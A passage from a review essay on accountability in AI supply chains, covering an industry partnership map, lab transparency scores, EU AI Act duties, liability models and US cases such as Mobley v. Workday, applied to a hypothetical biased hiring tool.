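Neumann and Singh extend this concern to safety testing in general. They argue that most evaluations either test models and other components separately or test a finished application without looking inside it. Both approaches can miss what they call a cascade, in which the effects of several components build up as each passes its output to the next.

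Their example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a response to a crisis, and the system files a formal report. The system has turned a moment of stress into an official case, although each component may have worked as its maker intended.

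A test of the whole chatbot could reveal that it files too many reports. Neumann and Singh accept this, but point out that such a test often can't show which components caused the problem or who should fix it. They want auditors to trace data between components and to test different combinations of them. This will be harder with AI agents, which can choose their tools while they work, so the next run may follow a different path from the one an auditor tested.

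The argument is conceptual, and the chatbot is hypothetical. Neumann and Singh do not measure how often cascades cause harm or how many cascades existing tests miss.

### A map of who supplies whom

The map by Cen and colleagues links organisations, whereas the graphs described so far link components. The team started with 36 companies and other groups that develop large models, and searched Google month by month, up to October 2026, for news of their partnerships, deals and investments. After removing organisations that appeared only once or twice and merging repeated reports from the same month, they had a network of 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

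They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand against the sources. For 45, all five details they examined were correct. One wrongly described an established relationship as a proposal, and they could not check the other four, in some cases because the page had disappeared. This suggests that the language model seldom invents relationships, but the check did not measure how many it misses. About 80% of the links rest on a single document, and documents can conflict. In February 2026, reports of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI ranged from about $20 billion to as much as $100 billion.

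Google has the most links, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A different measure, which estimates how far upstream each actor is, puts the chip manufacturer TSMC first among suppliers. US government agencies and companies such as Uber are near the other end. The links between companies are very unevenly spread:

| Part of the network | Companies | Share of links held by the top 10% | Number of equal companies that would give the same concentration |
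|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Computing and chips | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

The last column comes from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. The index sums the squares of the companies' shares, so a few large shares raise it sharply. Each share here is a share of reported links, so a billion-dollar chip order can count the same as a small software deal. Cen and colleagues think revenue shares would probably show more concentration.

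The map is weaker evidence than it first appears for Cobbe and colleagues' claim that the industry is consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Every search included the name of one of the starting companies, and all fifteen of the most connected actors were on that starting list. A search that began with hospitals or recruitment firms might have found different hubs. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of starting companies skews their rankings.

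Comparisons within the starting list are more informative, because the team searched for each company in much the same way. Google has 1,345 links and Elon Musk's xAI has 206, though press attention and Google's two entries on the starting list may explain part of the difference. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the six most connected companies when the map includes only links in which one organisation supplies another. The map is therefore consistent with the claim of consolidation but does not prove it, and it suggests that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are central companies too.

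The evidence that concentration is increasing is weaker. Cen and colleagues report that the share of links held by the top tenth of companies has risen overall since late 2022, despite a fall in the first year. But the number of companies with equal shares of links that would produce the same concentration has also risen, which suggests that concentration has fallen. Both could happen if the largest companies gained links while many small ones entered the network with only one or two.

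To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues divided the network into communities of closely linked actors and counted each actor's neighbours in other communities. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia had the most, and the team infers that the network is sensitive to their failure. This is plausible, but the count does not show whether customers could find a replacement, and a supplier with few direct customers can still be very hard to replace. TSMC ranks only eighth on this measure among computing and chip companies, even though it manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others.

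The map also contains cycles, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. Nvidia has invested in xAI, which trains its models on Nvidia's chips. Oracle has invested in the model developer Cohere and rents computers to it. The supplier then has a financial interest in its customer's success, so it might be more helpful or less willing to expose the customer's faults.

The map's most useful feature for accountability may be that people can trace a chain over several steps. For example, one path runs from OpenAI to ByteDance through a licence from Microsoft. But the map depends on public reports and is most complete around the large labs. It would probably never include a small vendor's contract with an employer, so it would be of little use to the rejected applicant.

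### What the labs disclose

A vendor could look at what AI labs publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large models on 100 yes-or-no questions about public disclosure. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

The fall partly reflects a harder test. Wan and colleagues left only nine of the questions unchanged, made several stricter and assessed a different set of companies. But some disclosure did get worse. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

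Companies disclosed least about what goes into a model, including its training data, averaging 9.2 points out of 34 on these questions. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three. The vendor would need to know what went into the model to find out whether the lab's text had biased it against career gaps. Companies did better on questions about the model's use and effects, including whether they give other developers guidance on using it responsibly, but averaged only 17.8 out of 36.

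The index covers only public information, so it would miss anything a lab tells a large customer in private. It assesses models from the first half of 2025, and practices may have changed since. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers, although one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for firms that sell to businesses.

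Some developers lack information about their own models. A developer that trains its model on rented computers may depend on the cloud company to learn how much energy the training used. Wan and colleagues now generally give a point to a developer that says it lacks such information and names the company that has it.

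## Who should answer for harm, and what the law says

European law already divides duties among the companies that build and use AI products, but most of its rules for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027. American courts mostly rely on older laws about discrimination and defective products. In both places, people disagree about which end of the supply chain should carry the duties, whether companies should have to do more than inform one another, and who should pay when nobody can separate one company's contribution to the harm from another's.

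### Duties upstream or downstream

Supporters of downstream duties argue that risk depends on use. A lab may sell the same model to a recipe website and a hiring software vendor, and only the employer using the vendor's software knows that nobody reads applications below its cut-off. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out, the company that uses a system best understands what will happen if it fails. The applicant also knows who the employer is, but not who the other companies in the chain are.

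Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Vendors have no duties under the law and can cite trade secrets to avoid taking part in an audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found the required reports from only 5% of employers. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, since some may have decided that it did not cover their tools. But applicants can't tell whether an employer without a report is exempt or ignoring the law.

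The argument for placing duties on AI labs is that a fault in a base model can reach every product built on it, and only the lab can correct it at the source. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that small companies selling directly to customers would often lack the power, access or skills to deal with such problems. Cobbe and colleagues, also in 2023, argued that European law burdened customers with duties that should fall on suppliers.

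Cobbe and colleagues use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as one example. Under it, a controller decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the responsibility, while a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. A company that sends data to an AI service is usually considered the controller and its supplier the processor, even though the supplier built the model, wrote the contract and largely determines what the service does. Cobbe and colleagues add that suppliers tend to claim the processor's role even when they use customers' data to improve their own products, a use that probably makes them controllers.

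The EU's Court of Justice has applied these labels flexibly. It looks at the facts rather than the contract, and it has accepted that several companies can be controllers at once, each for the part it influences. Cobbe and colleagues welcome this, but point out that it helps no one until somebody sues or a regulator investigates. Joint controllers must also agree how to divide their duties, which is difficult if they don't know about each other.

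Cobbe and colleagues' other example was the draft AI Act. Under it, a customer that used an AI service for a purpose the supplier had not intended could become responsible for how the supplier had trained and tested the service. The customer could not meet these duties, and the supplier would have none of them. Cobbe and colleagues feared that customers would pretend to comply, because the Act relied heavily on companies assessing themselves.

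### What the final AI Act changed

The final Act keeps the rule they criticised. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Employment is one of the high-risk uses, so an employer that used an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants could become a provider, with duties on data, testing and documentation. The employer in the invented case bought a tool made for hiring, so it remains a deployer. The vendor is the provider because it sells the tool under its own name.

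But the original supplier now has duties too. The EU set them out in July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. When another company takes over as provider, the original one must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. This answers much of the 2023 objection, but a supplier escapes these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The employer with the office chatbot would then be in the position that Cobbe and colleagues described, although it would have been warned and could buy a tool designed for hiring instead.

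General-purpose models have separate rules, under which the vendor may have become the provider of a new model when it fine-tuned the lab's. Under guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025, this happens only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the lab used 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

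The vendor's fine-tuning would fall far short of this. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the vendor used 300,000 résumés of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the résumés would take 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Five passes would take roughly 10²¹, or 0.01% of the operations used in the original training. The lab therefore remains the provider of the model, and the vendor is the provider of the hiring tool.

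The test spares small companies from documenting a model they did not train. But it is a poor guide to harm, because a small amount of training on biased résumés could change how a model treats thousands of people. This matters little in the hiring case, where the vendor has duties anyway. It matters more when a company fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to build on, because the rules on models would not require that company to document its changes.

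### Whether disclosure between companies is enough

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the lab to give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model or component, setting out the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Since the 2026 amendments, companies that breach these parts of Article 25 can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

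Disclosure is probably the least burdensome remedy, and these rules would give the vendor a legal basis for asking the lab about career gaps. Without one, the vendor depends on the lab's goodwill, and the labs' low transparency scores suggest that it may learn little that way.

In December 2026, however, only some of these duties apply:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 53: the lab's documentation for companies that build on its model | Since 2 August 2025; models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
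| Article 25: written agreements and help from original providers, for hiring tools | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties of providers and deployers of high-risk hiring tools | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for tools already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |

The Act's original text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, set the 2025 date for general-purpose models. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the 2026 amendments did not postpone it. The duties for hiring tools were due to start in August 2026 but were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, describes the delay as extra time that does not materially reduce the work companies must do.

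Vendors of older tools might have considerably less work to do. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union lets a vendor keep selling the same type and model of system without new duties as long as its design stays the same. A vendor that launches before December 2027 could rely on this for years. It is unclear whether retraining a tool on new résumés would count as a significant change in design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

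Sharma and Molamohammadi make the strongest case that disclosure will not be enough. They searched three databases for research on AI hiring, bias and accountability, and compared the EU Act with New York's law and Colorado's AI Act, which imposes duties on both developers and deployers. They argue that these laws help create the problem. Employment law assumes that an employer controls the whole hiring process, so it holds the employer responsible for components the employer cannot inspect.

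They also find it unclear what an audit should cover. An auditor could test each component of a hiring tool separately or all of them together. The components may change every few weeks, but New York requires an audit only once a year. An analysis of 116 audits filed there found missing demographic data and opaque methods.

It is also unclear at which stage of hiring bias should be measured. Under the US four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a sign of discrimination that the employer has to justify. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 35 women reach the employer's cut-off score of 70. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the tool fails. If the employer then hires ten men and nine women, the women's overall rate is 90% of the men's, so the process passes. Sharma and Molamohammadi consider the law ambiguous here, but the US Supreme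 Court settled part of the question in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). It held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory pass-or-fail step, which the cut-off in this example appears to be.

Sharma and Molamohammadi want continuous monitoring and audits of whole systems in use, as well as better documentation. Their study shows why disclosure may fail but not whether these alternatives would work. The audits filed in New York suggest that auditors need clear standards and access to the tools they audit.

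Disclosure is also more useful when somebody can act on it. The 2026 amendments let public bodies that enforce equality law obtain an AI system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market, which can request it from the provider or deployer. An equality body might therefore get the vendor's test results, which an applicant could not demand. This arrangement is closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than one in which documents pass only between companies.

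### Sharing liability, or making one company pay first

It seems fair to divide the cost of harm according to each company's contribution. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes tracing the human decisions behind an AI system, from the goal its developers set to how people supervise it after release. Each party's share would depend on how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose maker chooses the odds but not any particular roll. In the hiring case, the lab set some of the odds, while the employer directly decided what would happen to anyone who scored 58.

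*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes similar criteria for regulators: what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The company that uses the system would still be primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, and as a supplier it would benefit from that last point, though it could lose from the rest of the proposal.

Such criteria are hard to turn into numbers. Suppose a court values the applicant's loss at €20,000 and decides that the lab should bear 10% of it, the data company 30%, the vendor 40% and the employer 20%. If each pays only its own share and the data company has gone bankrupt, the applicant gets €14,000, after a dispute over how much each of the four companies contributed. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the full €20,000 from any one of the solvent companies, which then has to recover what it can from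 the others.

Joint liability is clearly better for the applicant, but the company that pays may have had little control over the harm, and its contracts may prevent it from recovering the money. A small vendor could go out of business because of a large lab's mistake. Hilbert would use joint liability only where nobody can divide the harm. But if the contributions to an AI system are as hard to separate as Hopkins, Cen and colleagues argue, joint liability could become the usual rule.

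The EU has chosen joint liability for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but need not prove that anyone was careless. A component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective, unless the fault lay in the design of the product around it. Courts can presume a defect when a company refuses to disclose evidence or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release.

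None of this is likely to help the rejected applicant. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or lost earnings by themselves. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including some discrimination claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

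Hilbert also suggests that pooled funds could pay some victims without a full dispute over causes. One model is the US vaccine injury programme, which is funded by a tax on every dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Another is the insurance pool to which all US nuclear operators contribute.

Hilbert's remaining model is Superfund, the US pollution cleanup law, which he describes as making each contributor liable for its share. But American courts have usually come closer to making one company pay first, by holding each polluter liable for the whole cost unless it can show that the harm is divisible.

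A fund could pay people quickly, and would still pay them something if a company had failed. But it might weaken each company's reason to be careful, since careful and careless companies could pay the same levy, and nobody would have to explain what went wrong. Hilbert sees funds as an addition to liability for fault, which would reduce this problem. A fund for hiring would still have to decide who had lost a chance of a job and how much that chance was worth.

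### Two American cases

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable for employers' hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and been rejected every time. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a claim proceed that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim.

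The 2024 ruling in this case allowed the claim to proceed, as Blycha and colleagues report. Hilbert writes that the company "was held liable", which overstates the ruling. The ruling still matters for the invented case, where the vendor's tool rejects people before anyone at the employer has seen their applications.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a supplier further upstream, Google. A mother sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss Google from the case. According to Hilbert, the court refused because Google had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks, although it had no direct part in running the chatbot. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will not decide when a supplier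 is liable.

An ordinary lab might be harder to sue than Google was. The allegations were that Google, the supplier, had an unusually close relationship with the other company and knew of specific dangers. A lab that sells access to thousands of customers on standard terms could more plausibly say that it knew nothing about the hiring tool.

### What the rejected applicant could get

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention reduces the risk of it. For the applicant, recourse might mean having a person read the application. Repair might mean correcting the tool, though that might come too late for this job. Reparation might be money, and prevention would have been better testing before the tool was sold.

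In the EU, recourse may be the easiest of these to get in December 2026. The GDPR restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, and where it allows them, it generally gives people the right to a human review. The employer's practice of leaving low-scoring applications unread appears to fall under this rule. The vendor might be responsible too, because in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily.

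Compensation is harder to get, because a career gap is not a protected characteristic. The applicant would probably have to show that marking down gaps puts women, disabled people or another protected group at a disadvantage, and the employer could try to justify the practice. One person's rejection is little evidence of such a disadvantage, so the applicant would need data about other candidates.

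| Party | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Owes the vendor documentation now and a written agreement from December 2027; owes the applicant little directly | No clear precedent for liability in a case like this |
| Data company | Has data protection duties for the résumés; will probably need a written agreement with the vendor | Difficult to reach, since it had no part in the decision |
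| Vendor | May be responsible for an automated decision now; becomes the provider of a high-risk system from December 2027 if the tool is new or significantly changed | May be liable as the employer's agent, if other courts follow *Mobley* |
| Employer | Answers for discrimination and automated decisions now; must also ensure human oversight and monitor covered tools from December 2027 | Answers for discrimination; in New York City, also needs an annual audit |

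The applicant would therefore do best to start with the employer, even though the cause may lie elsewhere. A request for personal data could reveal some of the other companies. Cobbe and colleagues note that people in the EU have a right to know who received their data, but that a company that does not know who the recipients are may give only general categories of recipient.

Market structure also affects which remedies are realistic. Hopkins and colleagues apply their four responses to a healthcare supply chain under vertical integration, horizontal integration and open competition, to show how a company's position and power influence its response to harm. These differences would also matter in hiring. A company that both trained the model and sold the tool could trace a fault without outside help, but it could also choose not to disclose it. In a competitive market, the employer could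 threaten to change vendors, but if most vendors relied on the same lab, the next tool might score the applicant lower for the same reason.
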